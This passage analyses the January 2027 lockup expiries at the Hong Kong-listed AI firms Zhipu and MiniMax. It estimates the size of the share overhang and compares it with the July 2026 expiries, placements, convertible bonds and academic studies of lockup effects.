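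JRJ reports a tranche 7.7 million shares larger than 虎嗅网 does. IDG and MPC VII each hold about that many shares, so JRJ's count may include one of those stakes while 虎嗅网's does not.

Liu's 63% is a share of what the article calls MiniMax's Hong Kong share capital, which excludes the founders' 81.1 million Class B shares. The 65% figure measures something different because it includes the October tranche and the shares that had traded since the listing.

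A figure of about 34% can come from two calculations. The founders' existing shares and everything in MiniMax Gene together made up 34.1% of the company in March, which is roughly what remained locked after October. CICC's figure of 146 million shares for the July tranche also comes to 34% after subtracting the stake of Alibaba, the tranche's largest holder.

The July placement lowered all these percentages but didn't change the number of shares in the tranche. CICC's 146 million shares were 46.6% of the company on the day they came free and 41.8% five days later, when MiniMax issued the new shares.

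## How large the overhang is

At the prices of 27 November 2026, the Zhipu shares that can trade in Hong Kong from 8 January were worth HK$62.5 billion, and the MiniMax directors' shares were worth HK$10.2 billion. The Zhipu tranche is nearly three times Zhipu's free float, while the MiniMax tranche is well under half of MiniMax's. The time the market would need to absorb either tranche is much less certain because trading volumes vary widely.

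| | Formula | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | | 465,623,090 (July) | 352,480,183 (11 November) |
| Tranche | | 178,282,205 | 91,494,505 |
| Free float | | 62,812,400 | 245,486,913 |
| Share price, 27 November | | HK$350.40 | HK$111.20 |
| Daily volume (assumed) | | 10 million shares | 5 million shares |
| **Market value** | Tranche × price | HK$62.5 billion | HK$10.2 billion |
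| **Ratio to free float** | Tranche ÷ free float | 2.84 | 0.37 |
| **Days of trading** | Tranche ÷ daily volume | 17.8 | 18.3 |

The prices come from 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026), a market report published a minute before continuous trading ended, so the official closing prices may differ slightly.

Zhipu's free float is the 43,032,400 H shares from its offering plus the 19,780,000 from the July placement, or 13.5% of the company. MiniMax's free float is 69.6% of the company, which is everything except the directors' shares and the 15.5 million staff shares. This assumes that all the outside pre-IPO investors are now free to sell. Adding up the estimated July and October releases, the original float and the placement instead gives about 237 million shares, which raises the ratio only to 0.39. If the staff shares are also released in January, MiniMax's tranche is worth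 HK$11.9 billion and the ratio is 0.44.

The press's 40% figure for Zhipu gives the same tranche only if it is applied to the 446 million shares that existed before the July placement. Applying it to today's 466 million shares gives 186 million, which is 8 million too many.

### What the market value leaves out

Market value, the measure used in headlines, is the least stable of the three. On 27 November Zhipu's shares rose 19.59%, which alone added about HK$10 billion to the value of the tranche. MiniMax's shares closed up more than 19% on 3 December (马, 2026, *港股大模型“双雄”齐涨，MINIMAX涨超19%*), and that evening the company released a new flagship model, M4. The shares rose over 17% more the next day (东方财富网, 2026, *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌*). Over the two days MiniMax gained about 39%, while Zhipu gained about 5%.

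The HK$10.2 billion figure for MiniMax is therefore probably too low by now. Each HK$10 increase in a company's share price adds HK$0.9 billion to the value of MiniMax's tranche or HK$1.8 billion to Zhipu's. At HK$500 a share, Zhipu's tranche would be worth HK$89 billion.

Comparing market values across dates can be badly misleading when prices have fallen. In July, *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (Chan, 2026) valued the shares about to come onto the market at US$11.5 billion, roughly the combined value of the two companies' July tranches. The January tranches are worth about US$9.3 billion at November prices, so January looks smaller by this measure.

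Zhipu's July tranche was 25.7 million shares, worth HK$41 billion at the 7 July price of HK$1,610. The January tranche has seven times as many shares but is worth only one and a half times as much, because the price has since fallen by 78%. At July's price, it would have been worth HK$287 billion. The lower price means buyers need less money to absorb the shares, but there may also be fewer buyers now.

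Market value also overstates the selling pressure if most holders keep their shares. A founder's stake counts in full even if the founder never sells. And the holders couldn't collect HK$62.5 billion by selling everything, because sales on that scale would push the price down.

Including Zhipu's unlisted shares, the 402.8 million shares whose lockup ends were worth HK$141 billion on 27 November, but more than half of them can't yet trade in Hong Kong.

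### Setting the tranche against the free float

The ratio to free float doesn't depend on the share price, so it allows a fairer comparison between January and July.

| Tranche | Shares released | Free float just before | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, July 2026 | 25.7 million | 17.4 million | 1.5 |
| MiniMax, July 2026 | about 146 million | 17.1 million | 8.5 |
| Zhipu, January 2027 | 178.3 million | 62.8 million | 2.8 |
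| MiniMax, January 2027 | 91.5 million | about 245 million | 0.4 |

Zhipu faces the larger release in January relative to the size of its market, whereas MiniMax faced by far the larger one in July. Zhipu's January ratio is still only a third of MiniMax's July ratio.

Zhipu's free float was worth HK$22 billion on 27 November, which is the amount its owners have chosen to invest in the company at the current price. If every holder in the tranche wanted to sell, buyers would have to find almost three times that amount in additional money.

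This ratio misleads when much of the free float isn't for sale. Before the July expiry, several of Zhipu's cornerstone investors announced that they would keep their shares. They held nearly 70% of the July tranche, according to 鲍 in *解禁日“不跌反涨”近13%后，智谱折价配售315亿港元*. These were statements of intent, not new lockups, so the shares still count as free float. But if those investors still hold all of them, only about 45 million Zhipu shares circulate, and the January tranche is four times as large.

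The same applies to MiniMax. 吕 and 刘 report that Alibaba and miHoYo promised in July to keep their MiniMax shares. Excluding the 56 million shares the two companies held before the listing raises MiniMax's ratio from 0.37 to 0.48, still far below Zhipu's.

Converting unlisted shares into H shares would raise Zhipu's ratio substantially, to 6.4 if the company converted all of them. That is an upper limit for later in 2027 and does not apply on 8 January.

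### Setting the tranche against daily trading

The daily volume should be measured in shares and averaged over at least 20 trading days, though 60 is better for shares this volatile. If only turnover in Hong Kong dollars is available, each day's turnover has to be divided by that day's price.

The daily volumes in the table are assumptions. For Zhipu, 10 million shares is a cautious round number based on a few busy days. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) reports that more than HK$2.9 billion of Zhipu's shares had traded by 11:17 on 24 November. Prices that morning ranged from roughly HK$325 to HK$390, so about 7 to 9 million shares traded in under two hours.

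Trading was even heavier by value on some days in September. Zhipu's turnover reached HK$8.4 billion on 8 September, the most of any share in Hong Kong, according to METROHK's *恒指跌0.38%收25,317，智譜全日成交84億居首* (2026). That was about 6% of all trading on the exchange. On 16 September, Zhipu's turnover was HK$13.5 billion, according to METROHK's *恒指全日微升0.19% 智譜成交135億冠絕大市* (2026).

Dividing the tranche's HK$62.5 billion by that last figure gives a misleading result of less than five days' trading. The tranche is valued at a November price, while the turnover is from September, on one of the busiest days rather than a normal one.

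For MiniMax, 5 million shares is little more than a placeholder, equal to 2% of its free float. On 4 December, more than HK$1 billion of its shares traded by 9:33, three minutes after the market opened, according to 上海证券报's *港股MINIMAX-W盘中一度涨超40%* (2026). That was the morning after the M4 release, and the shares rose more than 40% at one point. Average trading volume that includes such a day will make the overhang look small.

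Even an accurate figure for average daily volume can overstate how many buyers there are for a venture fund's stake. At 10 million shares a day, a sixth of Zhipu's free float changes hands daily, so many of those trades must be between short-term traders passing the same shares back and forth. These traders don't want to end the day owning more of the company, and a fund selling its stake needs buyers who will keep the shares.

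The measure can also exaggerate the problem, because large holders don't have to sell through the daily market. They can sell a block privately to a group of investors at a discount, in which case the discount matters more than the number of days. Zhipu did something similar in July, when it offered 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698, or 7% to 13% below that day's close. Selling that many shares on the exchange could have taken weeks.

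### If holders sell 5%, 20% or 50%

Nobody expects the whole tranche to reach the market. The next table shows what happens if holders sell only part of it, at the prices of 27 November and the same assumed volumes. It also assumes that these sellers account for a fifth of all trading, since anyone who tried to supply most of a day's volume would drive the price down against themselves. The formula is:

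Trading days = shares sold ÷ (daily volume × sellers' share of volume)

For 20% of the Zhipu tranche, that is 35.7 million ÷ (10 million × 0.2), or about 18 days.

| Part of tranche sold | Shares | Value | % of current free float | Trading days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 5% | 8.9 million | HK$3.1 billion | 14% | 4.5 |
| Zhipu, 20% | 35.7 million | HK$12.5 billion | 57% | 18 |
| Zhipu, 50% | 89.1 million | HK$31.2 billion | 142% | 45 |
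| MiniMax, 5% | 4.6 million | HK$0.5 billion | 2% | 4.6 |
| MiniMax, 20% | 18.3 million | HK$2.0 billion | 7% | 18 |
| MiniMax, 50% | 45.7 million | HK$5.1 billion | 19% | 46 |

The day counts for the two companies match only because of the assumed trading volumes. If MiniMax trades 10 million shares a day, its day counts halve. If sellers keep to a tenth of daily volume instead of a fifth, the day counts for both companies double.

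The free-float column is more reliable. If holders sold a fifth of the tranche at each company, the shares sold would equal more than half of the current free float at Zhipu and 7% at MiniMax.

For Zhipu, 45 trading days from 8 January would run until mid-March, so a sale of half the tranche would weigh on the shares for most of the first quarter, even if the sellers were patient. MiniMax's count may not start in January, since its directors probably can't trade until the company has published its annual results.

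### How the extra shares could lower the price

The most direct way a lockup expiry can lower the share price is through sales. At any moment, buyers have placed orders for a limited number of shares at each price, so a large seller uses up the highest bids and then has to accept lower ones. Selling slowly gives new buyers time to appear, which is why the number of trading days matters. Because the expiry date is public, other shareholders may sell early, and some of the fall can come before any lockup ends.

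A price can also fall without large sales if it was high partly because the free float was small. The UBS analyst Xiong Wei sees this small-float premium in both stocks. When few shares can trade, the most enthusiastic buyers compete for them and set the price. Locked-up holders who think the price is too high can't sell, so their view starts to affect the price only when the lockup expires.

For MiniMax, most of this adjustment should already have happened. Its free float has grown from 5.4% of the company at the listing to about 70%, and the directors' shares would raise it to 96%. Zhipu's free float would rise from 13.5% to 51.8% in one day. If either share still has a small-float premium, it's much more likely to be Zhipu's.

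It is hard to tell how much of this premium is left. By 27 November, Zhipu had fallen 88% from its June peak, but MiniMax had fallen 92% from its March peak with a far larger free float for much of that time, so other factors clearly contributed. 吕 and 刘 point out that the other premium Xiong sees, for scarcity, is also shrinking because more AI companies plan to list. That would lower both share prices regardless of the lockups.

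The premium also depends on whether holders are willing to sell. If Zhipu's early investors keep nearly all their shares, the free float will quadruple but the number of shares for sale will hardly change.

### Borrowed shares and the June pair trade

A larger free float also makes it easier to bet against a company. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The lender charges a fee, which is high when few shares are available. Lending shares transfers their ownership, so holders generally can't lend them during a lockup. When the lockup ends, more shares become available to borrow and the fee tends to fall.

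In June 2026 this was one argument for a popular trade. *智谱与MiniMax两级分化！市场出现AI大模型“多空配对交易”* (张) describes how investors bought Zhipu and sold MiniMax short. This pair trade makes money if Zhipu does better than MiniMax, even if both shares fall. Zhipu had risen about 170% since the end of March, and MiniMax had lost about half its value. Someone who had put HK$100 into each side at the end of March would have gained about HK$220 before borrowing costs. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, called the trade very profitable.

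The main reason for the trade was the two businesses. Zhipu had raised its prices without losing sales, while MiniMax halved the price of its M3 model a week after launch. But the July lockups seemed likely to help. 张 cites an HSBC estimate that about 65% of MiniMax's shares would come free, against 6% of Zhipu's, and analysts expected this to make MiniMax cheaper to short. (HSBC's figure is well above the 47% that CICC's share count implies, but the difference between the companies was large either way.)

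Zhipu's shares should become easier and cheaper to short in January, though that doesn't mean investors will short them. Zhipu's free float could grow to 3.8 times its present size, while MiniMax's would grow by little more than a third. Most of Zhipu's newly tradable shares would belong to outside funds, some of which may be willing to lend them for a fee. MiniMax's would belong to four directors, who are unlikely to lend them to people betting against their company.

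Short selling pushes prices down, but short sellers must eventually buy the shares back, which pushes prices up. Traders who shorted Zhipu ahead of January may buy back just as early investors begin to sell. A sudden price rise can also force short sellers to buy. Anyone short MiniMax overnight on 3 December faced a loss of more than 40% within minutes of the next morning's opening. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye said in June that shorting MiniMax was fashionable. Bank of America expected the shares to catch up once the market had absorbed the July tranche.

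### Index funds as buyers

The end of a lockup can also bring in some buyers. Both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June 2026, according to the Caixin article *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (杨, 2026). Funds that track the index must hold each member in proportion to its weight, which depends on the market value of its freely tradable shares, up to a cap. If more of Zhipu's shares count as tradable, its weight rises and the funds must buy.

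If index funds own 5% of the shares that now count toward the index, they will need roughly 5% of the shares that are added. If all 178.3 million H shares were added, the funds would buy about 8.9 million, enough to absorb the sales in the 5% row of the table above but far too few to absorb sales of 20% or 50%.

The real number may well be lower, because index compilers usually leave out founders' stakes and other large strategic holdings, even when no lockup applies. This hardly matters for Zhipu, where most of the H shares in the tranche belong to funds with small stakes. At MiniMax it could exclude nearly the whole tranche, since Yan alone holds 86% of it.

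The buying would also come late. Hang Seng reviews its indexes every quarter, and the two companies joined in June after a review in late May. On that schedule, the first review after the January expiry would fall in February, and its changes would take effect in March. By then, holders who wanted to sell quickly would have had two months to do it.

An expansion of the Hang Seng Tech Index might hurt both shares, because adding members usually reduces the weight of each existing one. 钛媒体's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%* mentions an expansion among the market news of 24 November, and 李 notes that the index had 30 members in July. Joining the index in June did little for the shares. 杨 reports that both kept falling after 8 June and had lost nearly half their value in two weeks.

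## What happened when earlier lockups ended

Shares usually fall only slightly when a lockup ends. American studies mostly put the average drop at between 1% and 3%, and a study of Hong Kong listings found no significant change in price. Zhipu and MiniMax moved much more in July 2026. Zhipu rose 13.35% on 8 July, the day its cornerstone investors could first sell. MiniMax fell 17.98% the next day, when the lockup ended on almost half its shares.

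### What the academic studies found

Researchers measure the effect with event studies. For each of many companies, they take the share's return over the days around the end of its lockup and subtract the market's return over the same days. They call the remainder the abnormal return. A share that falls 3% while the market falls 3% has an abnormal return of zero.

In *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001), Field and Hanka examined 1,948 lockups at American companies between 1988 and 1997, most lasting about 180 days. When the lockups ended, the average three-day abnormal return was −1.5%, and average trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital, and venture funds sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders.

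The drop seems to have shrunk since then. For American listings from 2004 to 2023, it averages about 0.7% over three days, although volume still rises by around 40%. Some of the fall may come before the expiry. Between 2000 and 2020, American shares showed no significant drop on the expiry day but lost 0.94% against the market in the five days before. Any remaining drop is odd, since everyone knows the date in advance. Trading costs may explain it, because a 1% gain isn't worth pursuing if buying and selling cost about as much.

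The effect was much larger in mainland China, where a 2005 reform allowed large blocks of previously untradable shares to be traded after lockups. From 120 days before those lockups ended to 20 days after, the abnormal return averaged −14%, with the largest part of the fall coming before the expiry. If Zhipu's shares follow that pattern, most of the effect will occur on days other than 8 January.

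*Price, volume and spread effects associated with the expiry of lock-in agreements* (Goergen, Mazouz and Yin, 2010) found a different pattern in Hong Kong, where trading volume rose when lockups ended but prices didn't change significantly. The gap between the highest price buyers offered and the lowest price sellers would accept also widened, probably because dealers feared trading against better-informed insiders.

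Their main explanation for the steady prices is that most newly listed Hong Kong companies are controlled by one or two non-institutional shareholders, who choose not to sell. They also suggest that earlier studies had made the drop well known, so traders trying to profit from it had already eliminated it. The insider sales that had to be reported didn't account for the extra volume. The researchers could have missed some sales, because insiders didn't have to disclose one that changed their holding by less than one percentage point.

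The first explanation fits MiniMax's January tranche well because two founders own nearly all of it. It doesn't fit Zhipu's tranche, because venture funds and other outside investors own most of those 178.3 million H shares. This makes Zhipu more like the companies where Field and Hanka found the biggest falls.

### Where the 4% figure comes from

TMTPost's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026), which covered the July expiries, gives more recent figures for Hong Kong. It reports that from 2022 to 2025, technology shares there fell by an average of about 4% in the three months after a lockup expiry and about 7% after six months. It cites no source for these figures.

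The numbers almost certainly come from Goldman Sachs. Zhang, in *How to ride out Hong Kong’s US$274 billion lock-up expiry wave*, attributes the same 4% and 7% to a June 2026 report by the bank. But Zhang describes them as median declines and doesn't mention technology shares or the years covered. Goldman may have given those details, or other articles may have added them when repeating the figures.

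The 4% fall is a median, so half the shares did worse and half did better, and some may well have risen. The average could be quite different if a few shares collapsed. Zhang also doesn't describe the 4% as a fall relative to the market, so part of it may reflect weak months for Hong Kong shares.

Individual stocks can do far worse. Shenzhen Dobot, a robot maker that listed in December 2024, fell as much as 16.3% on the first anniversary of its listing, when its pre-IPO investors could first sell, according to The Standard's *Lock up expiries drag down shares of listed Hong Kong companies*. On the same day, the drug developer TransThera fell about 17% and the parts maker Zhejiang Sanhua more than 6% as their cornerstone lockups ended. Dobot's expiry is probably the closest match for Zhipu's in January, although Dobot is a much smaller company.

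The best-known Hong Kong example is SenseTime, also an AI company, which lost almost half its value on 30 June 2022, six months after it listed. The wider market had little to do with the fall, since the Hang Seng Index slipped only 0.6% that day (Heng, *Hong Kong stocks log best month since October on China outlook*).

These cases show how far shares can fall when a lockup ends, but not how often that happens, because reporters are more likely to cover shares that crash than shares that barely move.

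### Four days in July

The two July expiries fell on consecutive days, and each company announced a share sale the day after its own.

| Close | Zhipu | Change | MiniMax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | HK$1,610 | | below HK$325 | |
| 8 July (Zhipu's expiry) | HK$1,825 | +13.35% | HK$362.60 | at least +11% |
| 9 July (MiniMax's expiry) | about HK$2,032 | about +11% | HK$297.40 | −17.98% |
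| 10 July | HK$1,640 | −19.29% | about HK$268.60 | −9.68% |

Three of these prices are calculated from other figures. Zhipu's close on 9 July is calculated from the next day's price and percentage fall, and MiniMax's close on 10 July from its market value. The upper limit for MiniMax's close on 7 July is based on the next day's high of HK$389.80, which was more than 20% above that close.

### Zhipu's expiry and share sale

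Zhipu's 46% slide from its June peak included a 14.6% fall on Monday 6 July, as Chan reported at the time.

The shares kept falling on the morning of the 8th, opening 2.9% lower and dropping nearly 10% at one point, 鲍 reports. They then rose to HK$1,918 and closed at HK$1,825. The cornerstone investors' 25.68 million shares, 5.76% of the company, had become tradable without visibly hurting the price.

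There are several possible reasons. Holders of most of the tranche had said they would keep their shares. Anyone who had sold short before the expiry had a reason to buy back when the feared selling didn't happen. JPMorgan had recently raised its target price for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 and praised its new model, GLM-5.2. The price alone can't show how much each contributed.

Zhipu used the higher price to raise money straight away. On 9 July it agreed to place up to 19.78 million new H shares at HK$1,588, 13% below the previous close and the bottom of the range it had offered. The sale was worth HK$31.4 billion before costs, about seven times what the company had raised at its listing. Zhipu planned to spend the money on research and computing, expansion and acquisitions, and working capital.

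Zhipu's shares rose, although a large sale at a discount normally pulls a share's price down towards the sale price. By midday on the 9th they were up 15.29%, after rising more than 20% earlier in the session, according to 财联社's *MINIMAX解禁首日港股AI双雄仍延续强势 智谱一度涨超20%* (2026). They closed about 28% above the placement price.

The 19.29% drop on Friday the 10th erased most of the two-day gain, but Zhipu still ended the week slightly above its pre-expiry price. The placement is a more likely cause of Friday's fall than the lockup expiry. Investors allotted new shares at HK$1,588 could sell existing shares at around HK$2,000 and replace them a few days later. The company had set no lockup on the buyers. The placement also created about three quarters as many shares as the lockup expiry had released.

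A larger fall, of 28.48%, followed on 17 July. The cornerstone investors had already been free to sell for seven trading days, so this fall is hard to attribute to the expiry. An event study covering three days would have excluded it and found Zhipu's expiry harmless, while one covering a month would have found a serious fall.

### MiniMax's expiry

MiniMax's tranche was far larger, at about 146 million shares, and included shares held by pre-IPO investors as well as cornerstone investors. 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) notes that these pre-IPO investors had accepted their six-month lockup voluntarily.

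MiniMax's shares jumped on 8 July, the day before the expiry, apparently because traders were betting that it would go as smoothly as Zhipu's. JRJ's *解禁首日雪崩！MINIMAX-W盘中大跌近20%* (2026) describes buyers pushing the price up more than 20% at one point, encouraged by promises from existing holders and support from foreign banks. Only 3.38 million shares changed hands that day.

On the 9th, MiniMax opened slightly lower at HK$359.80 and then climbed to HK$397, up more than 9% on the day. Around midday, 财联社 reported that the company had broken the "lockup curse", as Zhipu had the day before. Two hours later the shares were down 20%, and they closed at HK$297.40.

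The headline fall of 17.98% somewhat overstates the loss because it is measured from the high price on 8 July. By the end of its expiry day, MiniMax was down less than 9% from its 7 July close. That was still a bad two days, while Zhipu gained about 26% over the same period.

The Standard gives MiniMax's turnover on 9 July as HK$6.84 billion, nearly six times the previous day's. At that day's range of prices, between 17 and 24 million shares changed hands, at least as many as the entire free float a day earlier. Even if all of them came from newly released holdings, they would be no more than a sixth of the tranche. So a minority of holders, or possibly short sellers and nervous owners of the old free float, could have caused the whole fall.

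### MiniMax's share sale and convertible bond

Before trading opened on 10 July, MiniMax announced that it was raising HK$16.04 billion, with HK$9.54 billion from placing 35.6 million new Class A shares at HK$268 and HK$6.5 billion from a convertible bond. The company planned to spend 80% of the money on computing infrastructure and model research and the rest on selling its agent products worldwide, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

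The shares fell 9.68% that day, to within a dollar of the placement price, which was 9.9% below the last close. This looks like an ordinary reaction to a discounted share sale. If so, only the fall on 9 July should be attributed to the lockup expiry, not the combined 26% fall over the two days.

JRJ reports that more than 100 institutions took part in the sale of new shares and that orders came to seven times the amount on offer. Several pre-IPO and cornerstone investors bought more shares a day after they gained the right to sell the ones they already held.

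A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. The issuer here is MiniMax Innovations Limited, a subsidiary that MiniMax wholly owns, as its lawyers at Maples Group note. These are the main terms:

| Term | MiniMax's convertible bond |
|---|---|
| Amount | HK$6.5 billion, or about HK$6.43 billion after costs |
| Interest | None (zero coupon) |
| Repayment date | July 2027 |
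| Conversion price | HK$335 per Class A share |
| Premium to the last close (HK$297.40) | 12.6% |
| Premium to the placement price (HK$268) | 25% |
| New shares if every bondholder converts | 19,402,985 |

An early report in The Standard, based on sales documents that Bloomberg had seen, gave a coupon of 2.75% a year and repayment at 102.75% of the bond's face value. MiniMax must have dropped the coupon by the time of the sale, because it describes the completed issue as zero coupon.

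The company completed the placement on 14 July and the bond issue on 16 July. Its completion notice sets out how far the two could dilute existing shareholders:

| | Before | After the placement | If all the bonds convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 313,635,308 | 349,235,308 | 368,638,293 |
| Yan Junjie | 25.22% | 22.65% | 21.46% |
| Buyers in the placement | – | 10.19% | 9.66% |
| Bondholders | – | – | 5.26% |
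| Other shareholders | 74.78% | 67.16% | 63.62% |

Someone who owned 1% of MiniMax before the two deals would own 0.85% after full conversion.

Conversion now looks unlikely. MiniMax's shares would have to triple from their 27 November price of HK$111.20 before bondholders gained by converting. The full HK$6.5 billion was still outstanding at the end of October 2026, according to MiniMax's monthly return. Unless the price recovers, MiniMax will have to repay the money in July 2027, six months after its founders' lockup ends.

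That could dilute shareholders more than conversion would. To raise HK$6.5 billion at HK$111.20 a share, MiniMax would need to issue about 58 million new shares, three times as many as the bondholders could have claimed. It may well have enough cash to avoid this, since the placement alone brought in HK$9.44 billion after costs.

### Why both companies sold shares that week

Hong Kong's Listing Rules probably explain the timing of the two fundraisings. The rules bar a newly listed company, with some exceptions, from issuing more shares in its first six months. Both companies' bans ended at about the same time as their cornerstone lockups, and both raised money almost immediately.

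Investors could anticipate this. Stevan Tam of Fulbright Financial warned on 7 July of pressure from early holders taking profits and companies carrying out large placements. In the days before each expiry, the share price therefore probably reflected fear that the company would issue new shares as well as fear that early holders would sell.

Unlike in July, no ban on issuing shares ends in January. Zhipu's July promise not to issue more shares for 60 days ran out in September. Either company could still choose January for another placement, but no expiring ban gives them a reason to do so. A holder using July as a guide to January would therefore do better to exclude the price falls that came from the placements, including at least part of those on 10 July.

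### MiniMax's October expiry

MiniMax's next lockup probably expired on Friday 9 October 2026, releasing about 39 million shares by 虎嗅网's estimate. The date and size come from press forecasts made in June and July, so they are less certain than those of the July expiry.

The company's monthly return for October lists 271,377,649 Class A shares and 81,102,534 Class B shares, with no new issues during the month. It doesn't show whether any shares were released from lockup, because monthly returns count all existing shares, including those their holders may not yet sell.

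The price reaction also cannot be separated from the longer decline around it. MiniMax fell from about HK$268.60 on 10 July to HK$111.20 on 27 November, during a broad slide in AI shares. Finding any effect of the October expiry would require comparing the shares' daily returns in early October with those of the Hang Seng Tech Index, and checking whether volume rose on the 9th and stayed higher. Even then, the effect might be hard to detect because the tranche was small. By October MiniMax's free float was already close to 200 million shares, so another 39 million would have increased it by only about a fifth.

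The effect of the October expiry is not known. It would otherwise be a more useful precedent than July for MiniMax's January tranche, because the new shares in October and January are modest compared with the free float, whereas in July they were more than eight times as large.

### Why the two July reactions differed

Analysts offered two main explanations for the difference. Liu cites a general market view that MiniMax suffered because such a large share of its stock became sellable at once and because so many of the holders were financial investors. Venture funds must return money to their own backers within a set time, and they had paid much less for their shares than cornerstone investors had.

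| | Zhipu, 8 July | MiniMax, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Shares released | 25.7 million | about 146 million |
| Part of the company | 5.8% | 47% |
| Compared with the free float just before | 1.5 times | 8.5 times |
| Holders | Cornerstone investors | Cornerstone investors, venture funds and strategic investors |
| Fall from peak before the date | 46% in 15 days | 73% in 16 weeks |
| Change on the day | +13.35% | −17.98% |
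| New shares sold just after | 19.8 million | 35.6 million, plus the bond |
| New shares compared with the tranche | 77% | 24% |

The explanations are plausible, and academic work supports the one about venture funds. But MiniMax had both the larger tranche and the holders more likely to sell, so it's impossible to tell from July which mattered. Zhipu's January tranche would help to separate them, because its holders resemble MiniMax's July holders but, relative to the free float, it is only a third as large as MiniMax's July tranche.

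Public promises don't explain the difference, because investors in both companies had made them. The size of the earlier fall doesn't explain it either. MiniMax had lost nearly three quarters of its value since March, while Zhipu was still almost 14 times above its issue price. If a large fall beforehand meant that the expiry was already in the price, MiniMax should have done better that day.

It is hard to tell how much the approaching lockup expiries contributed to the share price falls before July. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reports that by 12 June Zhipu had dropped 45% from its high of 29 May and MiniMax 52.9% from that day's close. The headline connects the slide to the lockups, but the Hang Seng Tech Index had also lost 8.4% in a month, investors were moving money towards very large new listings, and SpaceX went public on 12 June. Ten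 days later Zhipu was at a record high with only 16 days left until its lockup ended, so fear of the expiry can't have been the main thing holding its price down.

### Other news in the same weeks

MiniMax had bad news of its own. Its M3 model came out on 1 June, and the shares fell 15.71% that day. The company had also started charging for some coding plans by the amount of text processed instead of the number of requests. According to developers' tests cited by 胡, this raised the cost of heavy use from 49 yuan to 175 yuan.

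Citi cut its target price for MiniMax from HK$1,330 to HK$533. According to Liu, it did so on 6 July, three days before the expiry, partly because of the weak response to M3. New Chinese rules on AI companions were also due to take effect on 15 July. They would ban virtual partners for minors and tighten supervision of apps such as MiniMax's Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, which together were the company's largest product line.

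Zhipu's news was much better. It had raised prices for online access to its models by 83% in the first quarter, and usage still grew by 400%. JPMorgan raised its price target for Zhipu at about the time Citi cut its target for MiniMax. One might have expected Zhipu to do better than MiniMax that week even with no lockups.

The investors whom 胡 interviewed saw the expiry as a catalyst for doubts that had been building since June. This seems about right for MiniMax, because a large release of shares lets people who already want to sell do so on a known date, while holders who think well of a company can ignore it.

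Small effects are also hard to detect in shares this volatile. A share that typically moves 10% a day, which is modest by the standards of that week, would typically move about 17% over three days. Detecting an average lockup effect of 1.5% against that much noise would take more than 500 such expiries. Two are enough to rule out that shares always fall when a lockup ends, but too few to estimate an average effect to apply to January.

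Which company fared worse also depends heavily on the end date. Zhipu released the smaller tranche and rose on the day its lockup expired, but by 27 November it was down 78% from the day before expiry, while MiniMax was down 69% from the day before its own.

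## How much of it is likely to be sold

Holders will probably keep most of the January shares for at least the first few months. At a reasonable guess, Zhipu's holders will sell about 26 million shares by the end of March, or 15% of the 178.3 million that can trade in Hong Kong. MiniMax's directors will probably sell nothing in January.

The Zhipu guess assumes that the founders, the staff vehicles, Meituan, Tencent and four state-backed funds sell almost nothing, and that the other holders in the tranche sell a fifth of their roughly 130 million H shares. The total would be about 13 million shares if those other holders sold a tenth, and about 52 million if they sold two fifths.

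Zhipu's free float has grown since July, which makes selling easier to absorb. On 16 September the company placed another 21,965,000 H shares at HK$714, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). The company's latest monthly return, 智谱's *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 263,059,605 H shares and 224,528,485 unlisted shares. Subtracting the locked H shares leaves a free float of 84.8 million, compared with 62.8 million after the July placement. The January tranche is therefore 2.1 times the free float, down from 2.8 times on July's share count.

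### Founders and staff

Founders tend to have most of their wealth in one company, which is a good reason to sell some of their shares. But their sales become public within days, and other investors may take them as a sign of lost confidence.

Both companies may also need to raise money in 2027. MiniMax must repay its HK$6.5 billion convertible bond in July. Zhipu issued a larger one in September, for 20.14 billion yuan (about US$3 billion), that also falls due in 2027. Its holders can convert at HK$892.50 a share, more than two and a half times the price on 27 November, so they will want cash unless the shares recover. If a founder's sales pushed the price down early in the year, the company would have to issue more new shares to raise the same amount.

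Zhipu's founders still have no H shares to sell. 智谱's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026) reports that shareholders with an interest in the vote at the 13 November meeting held 54,328,287 H shares and 138,576,763 unlisted shares. Those totals equal the listing-day holdings of the founders' group, Legend Capital, Meituan and Huakong Technology, so none of them seems to have converted any unlisted shares into H shares since the listing.

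There is also little time left to complete a conversion before the expiry. The mainland regulator has 20 working days to review a filing, so one completed on 7 December might not clear until 4 January. Unless a conversion is already under way, the tranche that can trade on 8 January will stay at 178.3 million shares.

Zhipu's two staff vehicles hold 10.0 million H shares, worth HK$3.5 billion on 27 November. Many employees must want some cash after the price fell 88% from its peak. However, chairman Liu Debing controls both vehicles, so the exchange's code on directors' dealings probably covers their sales. If Zhipu publishes its annual results in late March, the code's 60-day ban would begin in late January, leaving the vehicles about three weeks to sell. Newer staff awards of over 1.2 million H shares had not vested by the end of November.

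At MiniMax, tax could force some staff to sell. Mainland China taxes the gain on exercised employee options as salary, at rates of up to 45%, even if the employee keeps the shares. If staff exercised all 15.5 million options at once, paid almost nothing for the shares and owed the top rate, they would need to sell about 7 million shares to cover the tax. The real number should be much lower, because people exercise at different times and many pay a lower rate.

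### Venture funds

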